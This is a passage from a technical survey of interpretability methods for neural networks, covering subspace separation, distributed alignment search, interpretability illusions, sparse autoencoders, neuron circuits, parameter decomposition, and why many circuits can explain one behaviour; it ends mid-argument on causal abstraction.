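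Invertible maps also have an advantage in retrieval that is unrelated to separate functions. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, and these maps can improve the matches by shrinking coordinates that vary for irrelevant reasons. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the effect of removing it, because removal sets it to zero whatever its scale. The rise in style selectivity from 7.2 to 16.1 is therefore weaker evidence for non-perpendicular subspaces than the results from the motion and colour networks.

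Brain scans provide some evidence that the subspaces aren't arbitrary. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to texture and other local features, while the content subspace better predicted activity in higher areas associated with recognizing objects.

### Could the map create the separation?

A square matrix for a layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries, which gives it a lot of freedom to separate two functions. To test whether this freedom is enough by itself, Saha and colleagues generated 100 random maps for each learned map from the motion and colour networks. Each random map stretched the space by the same factors as the learned map, but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned ones.

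Random maps are easy to outperform because they weren't found by a search. The researchers therefore also repeated the training with shuffled answers, which keeps the search but removes any relation between the answers and the activity. The index was then 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base had the same effect, with selectivities between 1.00 and 1.03.

These controls rule out a separation that comes from overfitting, but they don't test what happens when both labels describe something real and the functions overlap. To test this, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the content of an image from its category, using pictures of handwritten digits in 100 styles, where the category is the digit. The content of a picture determines its category, so no subspace can contain the full content without also containing the category. The method correctly failed to separate the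 two, and the supposed category subspace was slightly worse than the content subspace at retrieving the category. The same procedure did separate content from style in these pictures.

Some maps for the image model had condition numbers around 10,000. In the example with two signals, a number that large would mean the directions were about a hundredth of a degree apart, although stretching a few coordinates can also produce it. Saha and colleagues report that the separation appeared across a wide range of condition numbers. It was also stable across subspace sizes as long as neither subspace took up more than about 40% of the dimensions.

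### Matching subspaces to the steps of an algorithm

If removing a subspace harms a task, the subspace could contain almost anything the task needs. Distributed alignment search tests the more specific claim that a subspace holds a particular variable of a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method with a network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8.

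Suppose the proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. For the input (0, 1), the neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". For (1, 1), they have values 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". Copying h1's value from the second case into the first gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". It would have changed to "true" if h1 held the first input. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate instead and rotating again gives the neurons their values for (1, 1), and the output becomes "true".

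The score is the share of such exchanges after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to maximize this score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the search found subspaces for these decisions that scored 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 60% at best, and chance is 50%. The subspace scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. The subspace for the first pair's decision did not contain the identity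 of the first object in usable form, so the network seems to have computed whether the pair matched.

In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". One subspace scored 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second", but this score was misleading. A further search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one representing each word. The model had stored both words there, and their relation could be found only by comparing them.

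The search can also succeed in a network that computes nothing useful. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that had 16 inputs and performed at chance. It couldn't raise the score when the hidden layer was small, but could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A wide random layer contains so many mixtures of the inputs that some rotation can exploit them. Testing untrained networks would also be an informative control for content and style, since random layers can preserve a lot of information about an image.

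*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies distributed alignment search as a "what-then-where" method, because researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for where the network implements it. The method of Saha and colleagues also requires researchers to choose the two functions first, so a failed search may mean only that they chose the wrong ones.

The two methods treat the remaining dimensions differently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as assigning activity that doesn't affect behaviour to an extra subspace. In the motion and colour networks, the residual did affect behaviour, so one can't assume that dimensions outside the named subspaces have no effect on it.

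### Effects through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) objected to all such interventions because intervening on a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even when the network never uses that subspace for the variable in question.

Their example has three neurons that receive a single number x:

h1 = x,  h2 = 0,  h3 = x,  and the output is 2h2 + h3.

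The number reaches the output only through h3. Nothing reads h1, and h2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h3 entirely, and copy the activation along it from another input, x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h1 and h2. The output becomes

2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′,

as if the direction had contained the variable all along. The intervention has taken information from a neuron that nothing reads and pushed it into one that is normally silent.

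Removal experiments have the same problem. Setting the activation along this direction to zero subtracts x/2 from each of h1 and h2, so the output becomes −x + x = 0, and the function appears to be lost. Yet setting both h1 and h2 to zero, which removes this direction and the rest of their activity, leaves the output at x.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models, in the Mary and John task from section 4 and in factual recall. They also presented a successful subspace intervention for the Mary and John task, for which earlier analysis of the circuit had shown where to expect the variable.

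Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would consider correct. They also argued that the illusions in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. The reply weakens the claim that illusions are common in practice, but the arithmetic of the example still holds, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself show which pathway produced the effect.

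Distributed alignment search is especially prone to this problem because it selects directions by the effect of intervening on them. Saha and colleagues instead train their subspaces to contain the answer and test the effect of removing them afterwards. In the three-neuron example, their objective would not favor the misleading direction over h1 or h3.

Another check is whether the damage disappears when a larger subspace is removed, as it does in the example. In the motion and colour networks, the index rose until the subspaces had 15 to 20 dimensions, then stayed level up to 50. This is some evidence against a dormant pathway, but each size had its own trained map, so the smaller subspaces don't necessarily lie inside the larger ones.

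### Why another study found separate neurons

Saha and colleagues found little or no separation between neurons in language models, whereas Han and colleagues (section 6) found largely separate neurons for four domains. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Saha and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | Syntax and meaning | Language and three kinds of reasoning |
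| Model size | 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Activations | Layer output, averaged over the words | Neurons inside the MLP blocks, at the last position before the answer |
| Selection | All coordinates, divided into blocks | Top 0.1% of neurons for each task |
| Test | Retrieval | Loss of accuracy |

The results don't contradict each other, because the studies separate different functions. The language domain of Han and colleagues consists of six tasks on syntax, one on word forms and one on word meaning. They treat all eight as one function, so they don't test the division that Saha and colleagues looked for. Similarly, research on the human brain has found a separate network for language, but attempts to separate syntax from meaning within it have not found a reliable division between small regions.

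Model size probably matters less. GPT-2 small, the control in section 6, is smaller than every language model Saha and colleagues tested, yet its neurons still separated language from reasoning to some extent.

Where Saha and colleagues measured may matter most. They measured the layer's output in the residual stream, which the architecture gives no privileged basis (section 1), unlike the neurons inside an MLP block. The linear map from those neurons to the residual stream can spread a single neuron's contribution over every coordinate, so their permutation test could miss even a perfectly specialized MLP neuron. Averaging over the words also weakens the signal from a neuron that is active at only one of them.

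The selection rule widens the gap, because the domains look less separate when the selection includes more neurons (section 6). The top 0.1% of the 1,024 coordinates in a layer output of Pythia 410M would be a single coordinate, whereas a permutation has to fill whole blocks with coordinates.

To settle how much each difference contributes, an experiment could apply both permutations and rotations to the same MLP neurons, using syntax and word meaning as the two functions and measuring accuracy after removal. If permutations separated the two functions there but not in the same model's layer output, the place of measurement would explain the disagreement. If only rotations separated them in both places, syntax and meaning would share neurons even in the MLP, where the neurons form a privileged basis.

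## Decompositions learned without choosing the functions first

The searches in section 7 require researchers to first choose two functions or propose an algorithm. Nobody can list everything a language model does, so those methods can't divide up a whole model. An alternative is to assume that each input uses only a few of the network's parts and search for parts that make this true. Researchers have tried this with activations, with neurons and their effects on the output, and with weights.

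### Activations as sums of a few directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector h from a dictionary of directions d1, d2 and so on, each of length one. For every direction it computes a number, called a latent, that can't be negative:

fi = ReLU(wi·h + bi).

It then adds up the directions in these amounts, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is Σ fi·di plus a constant vector. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

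‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfi.

The squared length measures the error, the sum penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

Each direction can involve every neuron, and the dictionary usually has several times more directions than the layer has neurons, which allows for superposition. Like an SAE, ICA (section 2) finds directions, but it optimizes for independence rather than sparsity.

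A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its latents replace the block's neurons. An SAE only redescribes the activations at one point in the network.

Rebuilding a layer in this way loses information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a result that when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. The reconstruction error could contain parts of the computation that the dictionary doesn't describe.

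### Why dictionaries of different sizes disagree

The coloured shapes from section 1 show a more basic problem. Suppose a layer gives each of four colours and four shapes its own direction, with all eight directions at right angles to each other and of length one. The activation for a green square is the sum of the "green" and "square" directions. A dictionary of these eight directions reconstructs it with two latents of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one direction for each of the 16 combinations reconstructs it with a single latent of √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so if an SAE has enough latents, training will favour the 16 combinations for their lower penalty, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

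Researchers call this feature splitting. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from large SAEs into small ones. Some added information that the small SAE had missed, so its dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany", so entries in the large dictionary could be divided further. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the purpose, or finding another method if one wants a unique set of parts.

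Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting latents scored about as high on an automated interpretability test as latents from trained transformers. A latent that responds to one kind of word may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that training the network created the part it describes. The latents of trained networks may still be meaningful. A more demanding test is to remove a latent's direction from the trained model and measure how the model's predictions change.

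### Circuits made of neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers believed that neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

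To trace a circuit, they compared each sentence with a copy whose subject differed in number (singular or plural). They scored each neuron as in attribution patching (section 6), by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope, but they calculated the slope with each nonlinearity frozen at its current strength, so that it acted like multiplication by a constant. This requires one backward pass through the network, whereas the standard alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations (ten in their experiments).

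They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their mean activations, and measured

faithfulness = (P(circuit) − P(none)) / (P(all) − P(none)),

where P is the model's preference for the correct verb form when only those neurons work normally. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit's neurons set to their means and the others left alone, so it should be 0.

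About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word position, came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits of latents from a published set of SAEs, which had eight times as many latents as the layer has coordinates, were no smaller. Circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP block's output had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of its neurons. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used these output coordinates as the "neurons", but the output belongs to the residual stream, which by design has no privileged basis. This supports the suspicion in section 7 that people can fail to find specialized neurons because they look in the wrong place.

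Two hundred neurons are few for a model of this size, but far more than a pair or a triplet. Arora and colleagues also measured the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach 80% faithfulness. The attention layers remained active throughout, so the result concerns only the MLP's part in the task.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same method produced a more readable circuit for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions, which another model had written automatically. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

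The team tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the group for saying a capital could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

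The main objection is that finding a small circuit for one task doesn't mean each neuron has a single role, because the same neuron may take part in many other circuits. Choosing 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues reply that neurons at least belong to the original model, whereas an SAE leaves some error unexplained and may split one feature into several. They acknowledge that their circuits are still too large to interpret easily, and that someone needs to find a principled way to group the neurons.

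### Patterns in what neurons contribute

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, offer a way to form such groups. Their method, CODEC, applies an SAE to the neurons' effects on the output instead of to their activations. The simplest measure of neuron j's contribution to an output y is

cj = hj × (slope of y with respect to hj).

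A very active neuron's contribution can be zero if nothing relevant depends on it, or negative if it suppresses the output. The researchers used integrated gradients for their main results, which makes the contributions add up to the output.

The researchers applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. The neurons in each channel of the network apply the same weights at different positions in the image, so the researchers summed each channel's contributions over all positions. They measured contributions to the score of the class that the network ranked first. CODEC then described the contributions to each decision as a sum of a few "modes", each a pattern of non-negative weights over the channels. The modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions.

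CODEC learned the modes without image labels, but many modes corresponded to particular classes more closely than individual channels did. To test this, the researchers used the labels to find the modes that best matched a class, then removed the channels with the largest weights in those modes. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, contributions were more useful than activations for identifying the necessary channels. Removing channels worked less well in a vision transformer.

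The modes barely changed when training started from a different random seed. But a larger dictionary produced more modes related to each class, and the extra ones seemed to contain redundant information, so dictionary size is somewhat of a problem for CODEC too.

A more basic objection is that the removal test removes whole channels rather than the pattern over them, so it can't show that two modes with the same channels are separable. This doesn't matter for classes that depend on different channels, and the black widow result suggests that such classes exist.

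### Dividing the weights

SAEs and CODEC describe what happens in a network when it processes an input. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights that make it happen. Its basic piece is a matrix UVᵀ, where V is the one direction that the piece reads from and U is the one direction that it writes to. A weight matrix W is then a sum of such pieces plus a small remainder:

W = U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + … + Δ.

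The number of pieces may exceed the number of rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it took a lot of compute, and it used gradients to estimate which components were necessary for a given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, introduced the smaller pieces and trained a separate network to predict which ones were necessary. It checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Both methods were mostly limited to toy models. Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

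Their version makes four demands:

- The pieces, with the remainder, add up to the original weights.
- Few pieces are necessary for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- Each piece is simple.

For every piece and word position, the separate network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

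m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training measures how much the model's output changes when r is random, and also how much it changes when an adversary adjusts r to make the change as large as possible. The training objective penalises both kinds of change, as well as high importances.

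Each piece is fairly simple because it reads and writes only one direction, but it could still serve two unrelated purposes. Goodfire, the company where Braun works, describes a further penalty that discourages this. If a piece has an importance of 1 at n positions, the penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). Splitting a piece needed at 500 of 1,000 positions into two pieces, each needed at 250, therefore reduces the total penalty from 4.48 to 3.99, averaged over all 1,000 positions.

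### Why unnecessary pieces must be harmless

The third demand prevents feature splitting. Suppose a matrix copies the eight directions for colours and shapes unchanged. It could be divided into eight pieces, one for each direction. Copying a green square takes two of these pieces. The other six have no effect on it at any strength, because they respond only to directions at right angles to it.

One could instead make 16 pieces, one for each combination of colour and shape, and scale each to copy its own combination correctly. A green square would then need only one piece, but the pieces that share its colour or shape, such as those for green circles and red squares, also respond to it at half strength. With all 16 pieces present, the output contains 2.5 times the right amount of "green" and "square", and half a unit of every other colour and shape. Random or adversarial values of r expose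 this error, so training rules out this split.

Braun and colleagues tested this by repeating the decomposition with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces. The number of pieces used stayed about the same. But when they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents used grew.

The main decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position. The table shows the model's loss in predicting text when different sets of pieces are kept and the rest are removed. Lower losses are better, and the last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

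| Pieces present | Loss | Share of training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Putting the pieces with an importance of 0 back at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84. The loss would not change if these pieces were unnecessary, so together they still contribute to the model's performance. The result nevertheless compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, which came from replacing only one layer, although the two models differ enormously in size.

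When each method used its standard training objective, the pieces also reconstructed the model more accurately than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the methods used the same objective.

### One behaviour across several attention heads

The clearest mechanisms were in attention. An attention head decides how much information to take from each earlier word by computing a score for it. The score is the dot product of a query, which one weight matrix computes from the current word, and a key, which another matrix computes from the earlier word. If both matrices are sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

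score = Σ (VQ·x)(UQ·UK)(VK·y),

where x is the activation at the current word and y the activation at the earlier one. The middle factor depends on the head, and also on the distance between the words. In the second attention layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 pairs. Here a full table of pairs determines the scores, apart from the remainder, because a dot product involves only two things at a time.

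One query piece and one key piece together direct attention to the most recent words, and both are necessary almost everywhere. The pair has this effect in most of the layer's six heads, although researchers usually attribute the behaviour to a single "previous token head", and one head in this layer fits that description. Removing the query piece strongly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other query pieces changed little.

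The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. This interaction moves information from the last boundary in the text, and the heads do this over different distances. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually necessary only after words such as "it" or "there". It interacts, mainly in one head and less strongly in another, with two key pieces that detect those words.

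These results include parts that are spread across several attention heads, just as a subspace can be spread across several neurons. An analysis that removed one head at a time would attribute the previous-word behaviour to several separate heads and miss the mechanism they share.

### Six pieces or 150

Braun and colleagues also traced individual predictions through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction without the others, and found a set of six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

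The six pieces are an incomplete explanation because they promote "her" without suppressing the alternatives. When an adversary chose which of the other pieces to include, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against the adversary kept 150 pieces, and an adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443.

The paper argues that other methods for finding circuits probably have the same weakness, because they test a circuit only with everything else removed at once. This criticism also applies to the 200-neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues found that removing only the circuit destroyed verb agreement, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. But they did not test whether it still works when only some of the other neurons are removed.

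A smaller experiment shows that the interaction between two pieces depends on how one measures damage. In the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. This falls to 0.158 without the first piece, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without both. By the formula in section 6, the interaction is 0.192, so the joint damage is smaller than the sum of the separate damages. But probabilities can't fall below zero, which compresses large effects. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the separate damages are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.18. The joint damage is 3.22, so the interaction is close to zero.

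### Editing one piece

If a piece has one role, changing it should change only one behaviour. Braun and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its writing direction U with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They left the reading direction V unchanged, so the edit mostly took effect where the piece was already active.

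For comparison, they trained LoRAs, small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix, to make the same change. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but text in general more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The team had picked an unusually favourable behaviour, since the model has several pieces that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. The experiment shows that one can use a piece to make a predictable edit, but not that this is the best way to edit a model.

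### How much robustness to require

The main objection to the decomposition is that it doesn't fully meet its third demand. Braun and colleagues measured how much an adversary could change the model's predictions by altering only the supposedly unnecessary pieces. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer search produces predictions that are confidently wrong.

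They reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose a hundred unused circuits in superposition each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes every circuit with negative noise leaves a total of about 0.5, even though the network uses none of these circuits for that input. To keep the adversary from tailoring its choices to each input, the tests force it to use the same choices for a whole batch of texts. The divergence of 40.2 arose under this restriction, so cancelled noise on individual inputs is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

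The network that predicts the importances is another weak point. The dimensions Goodfire gives imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also reads the whole text, including words that come after the current position. A network of that size could memorise a lot about which pieces to keep. The third demand limits the harm, since the importance network can force pieces to stay but not to be absent. But the pieces alone don't explain why an input needs some of them and not others.

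The method for grouping pieces into larger components considers only pieces that matter at the same word position, so it can miss a mechanism that spans several positions. The traced paths show how strongly one piece affects another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. The penalty for complexity is a substitute, because nobody has yet found a general measure of simplicity.

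### What each method would find in two neurons

The two-neuron layer from section 1, where h1 = (a + b)/√2 and h2 = (a − b)/√2, shows how the methods differ. Suppose now that a and b are never negative, usually zero, and rarely active together.

| Method | What counts as a part | Can a part span all neurons? | Result for the two-neuron layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in activation space | Yes | Separates a from b |
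| Neuron circuits | A neuron | No | Puts both neurons in both circuits |
| CODEC | A pattern of contributions | Yes | Finds the same pattern for a and b |
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of a weight matrix | Yes | Separates a from b |

When a = 1 and b = 0, an SAE with a direction for a needs a single latent of 1. An SAE that used the neuron axes would need two latents of 0.71, which have a higher total penalty. Parameter decomposition splits the matrix that produces h1 and h2 into one piece that reads a and one that reads b. Each piece writes to both neurons, and removing one piece leaves the other's signal intact.

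CODEC finds a pattern that involves both neurons but can't distinguish the two signals. If the output is a and only a is active, each neuron contributes half of it. If the output is b and only b is active, each neuron again contributes half, because h2 and its readout weight are both negative and their product is positive. Multiplying by the weight cancels the minus sign that distinguishes the signals, which was also lost in the weight-based clustering in section 5.

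The two successful methods depend on a and b rarely being active together. If both were active on every input, every description would need at least two parts, and sparsity would not favor a and b. An SAE might add a third direction for when both are active, because a = b = 1 makes h equal to (√2, 0), which one latent of 1.41 can rebuild with less total activation than two latents of 1.

The addition network from section 3 violates this assumption because it uses every frequency group for every sum. Each possible value of a and of b has its own input line, so parameter decomposition could divide the input weights into one piece per value. Each sum would then need only two pieces, and the rest would have no effect at any strength. Dividing the same weights by frequency would require several pieces for every sum. The method would therefore divide the weights by input value rather than into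 the frequency groups that explain how the network adds.

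## How to argue that a decomposition is real

The methods in section 8 divided the same two neurons in different ways, so anyone who claims to have found the parts of a network needs evidence that could have counted against the claim. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) explains that breaking a capacity down into simpler functions shows only how a system might work, and that those functions need not match its physical components one to one. A proposed decomposition can fail any of the six tests below.

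| Test | What passing it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parts together reproduce the behaviour | Something essential is missing | Other sets of parts may do the same |
| Changing one part has the predicted, selective effect | The part merely correlates with the function | The change may act through a route the network doesn't normally use |
| The description is shorter than the network | The parts only restate the weights | Another division may be equally short |
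| The method finds nothing with random labels or weights | The method produces such parts from anything | Real structure may have the wrong description |
| Rival decompositions do worse | The choice of parts was arbitrary | Nobody can try every rival |
| Predictions hold on new inputs | The parts fit only the examples used to find them | Other kinds of input may behave differently |

### Many sets of parts can reproduce one behaviour

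Suppose 30 parts of a network raise or lower the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. Twenty parts contribute +1 each and ten contribute −1, so the lead is 10. Any ten of the positive parts give the same lead on their own, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Two such sets may have no parts in common. If we also count larger sets, about 30 million of the billion possible sets give a lead of exactly 10.

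*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour of a language model. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the model that some of them must produce almost the same output. If the correct answer scores well above the other answers, the small differences between these outputs don't change the prediction.

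Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because all 184,756 sets have ten parts. Asking what every part does helps more, because the full description, with twenty parts for the answer and ten against it, doesn't require choosing between sets. A set of ten positive parts also fails once an adversary puts the negative parts back, much as the six-piece explanation in section 8 did.

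Published circuits aren't always minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to existing circuits and found that two of them approximated the model almost as well with 20% of their connections removed.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

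A single neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate. For example, a neuron that computes x + y for binary x and y has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activity, and each additional neuron like this multiplies the number of possible interpretations of the network.

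The team also started with two algorithms for XOR and then searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements of the algorithms that perfectly passed the exchange test from distributed alignment search (section 7), including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

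Part of this ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. "This neuron computes x + y" is more exact than either AND or OR, and it removes the need to choose between them. But describing neurons this way wouldn't reduce the 85 circuits to one, and Méloux and colleagues report that using simplicity as a criterion didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

### When one pair is enough

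Stricter criteria can leave far fewer candidates. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the Mary and John task from section 4. They copied the activations of a set of heads from one prompt into another and measured how often the model gave the answer that fitted the first prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass their threshold. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two. In each of these, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough.

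This is the most favourable result for pairs of components in a language model, although these are attention heads rather than neurons. The researchers could know that the pair was unique only because they had tested all the others. The result doesn't explain how the model computed the answer that the two heads carry.

The number of heads also depends on the threshold. When the researchers required a success rate above 95%, some of the five models needed three heads. In one language model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Claims close to a threshold also take more trials to establish. By their formula, with a 90% threshold and an acceptable error rate of 5%, confirming a set that succeeds 95% of the time takes at least 180 trials on average, while confirming one that succeeds 91% of the time takes at least 5,200.

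*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about leads, since a confident model can tolerate larger errors. But that argument is about circuits drawn from the whole model, and this experiment searched within small groups.

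### A short description does not choose the parts

A 100-by-100 weight matrix W has 10,000 entries. Suppose W is the sum of two matrices, A and B, each of rank 5, meaning that each reads five directions and writes five. Each takes 5 × (100 + 100) = 1,000 numbers to describe, so W takes 2,000. A matrix of random entries almost certainly has rank 100 and can't be compressed this way, so the shorter description is good evidence that W has structure.

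It is no evidence for A and B in particular. Let the columns of U be the ten writing directions and the columns of V the ten reading directions, so that W = UVᵀ. For any invertible 10-by-10 matrix G,

W = (UG)(G⁻¹Vᵀ).

The first five columns of UG and the first five rows of G⁻¹Vᵀ make a new rank-5 matrix, and the remaining columns and rows make another. These two matrices also add up to W and take 2,000 numbers to write down. The same construction splits any rank-10 matrix, whether or not the two halves correspond to anything in the network. Of the 100 degrees of freedom in G, 50 only change how we write each part, and the other 50 change the parts themselves. So there are infinitely many equally short splits, and choosing one takes 50 numbers that W doesn't determine.

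The inputs can determine how a rank-10 matrix W splits into two rank-5 parts, A and B. Suppose some inputs use only A, because they are orthogonal to everything B reads, and the rest use only B. If the inputs are varied enough, the outputs for the A-inputs span a five-dimensional subspace, and the outputs for the B-inputs span another. If a rank-5 part handles all the A-inputs by itself, it has to write into the first subspace, and its partner has to write into the second. Because W has rank 10, the two subspaces have no direction in common, so every output of W divides into a piece from each in exactly one way, which determines A and B completely.

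Parameter decomposition (section 8) is a way to look for this kind of evidence. The evidence is missing when every input uses both parts, as in the addition network. We then need another reason to prefer a split, such as how later layers use the outputs.

A fair measure of a description's length also includes anything needed to use the description. For parameter decomposition, that could include the network that predicts which pieces matter, and counting this network would make the explanation longer than the model it explains.

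### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

Exchange tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for reverse-engineering networks. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. Comparing the two requires a map from activations to variables, and a sufficiently flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

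Take a network with two neurons, h1 = x and h2 = y, where x and y are bits. The network outputs h1, so it simply copies x. A roundabout algorithm for the same task computes v = x XOR y and then outputs v XOR y, which also equals x. To "find" v in the network, we can use the map

(h1, h2) → (h1 XOR h2, h2).

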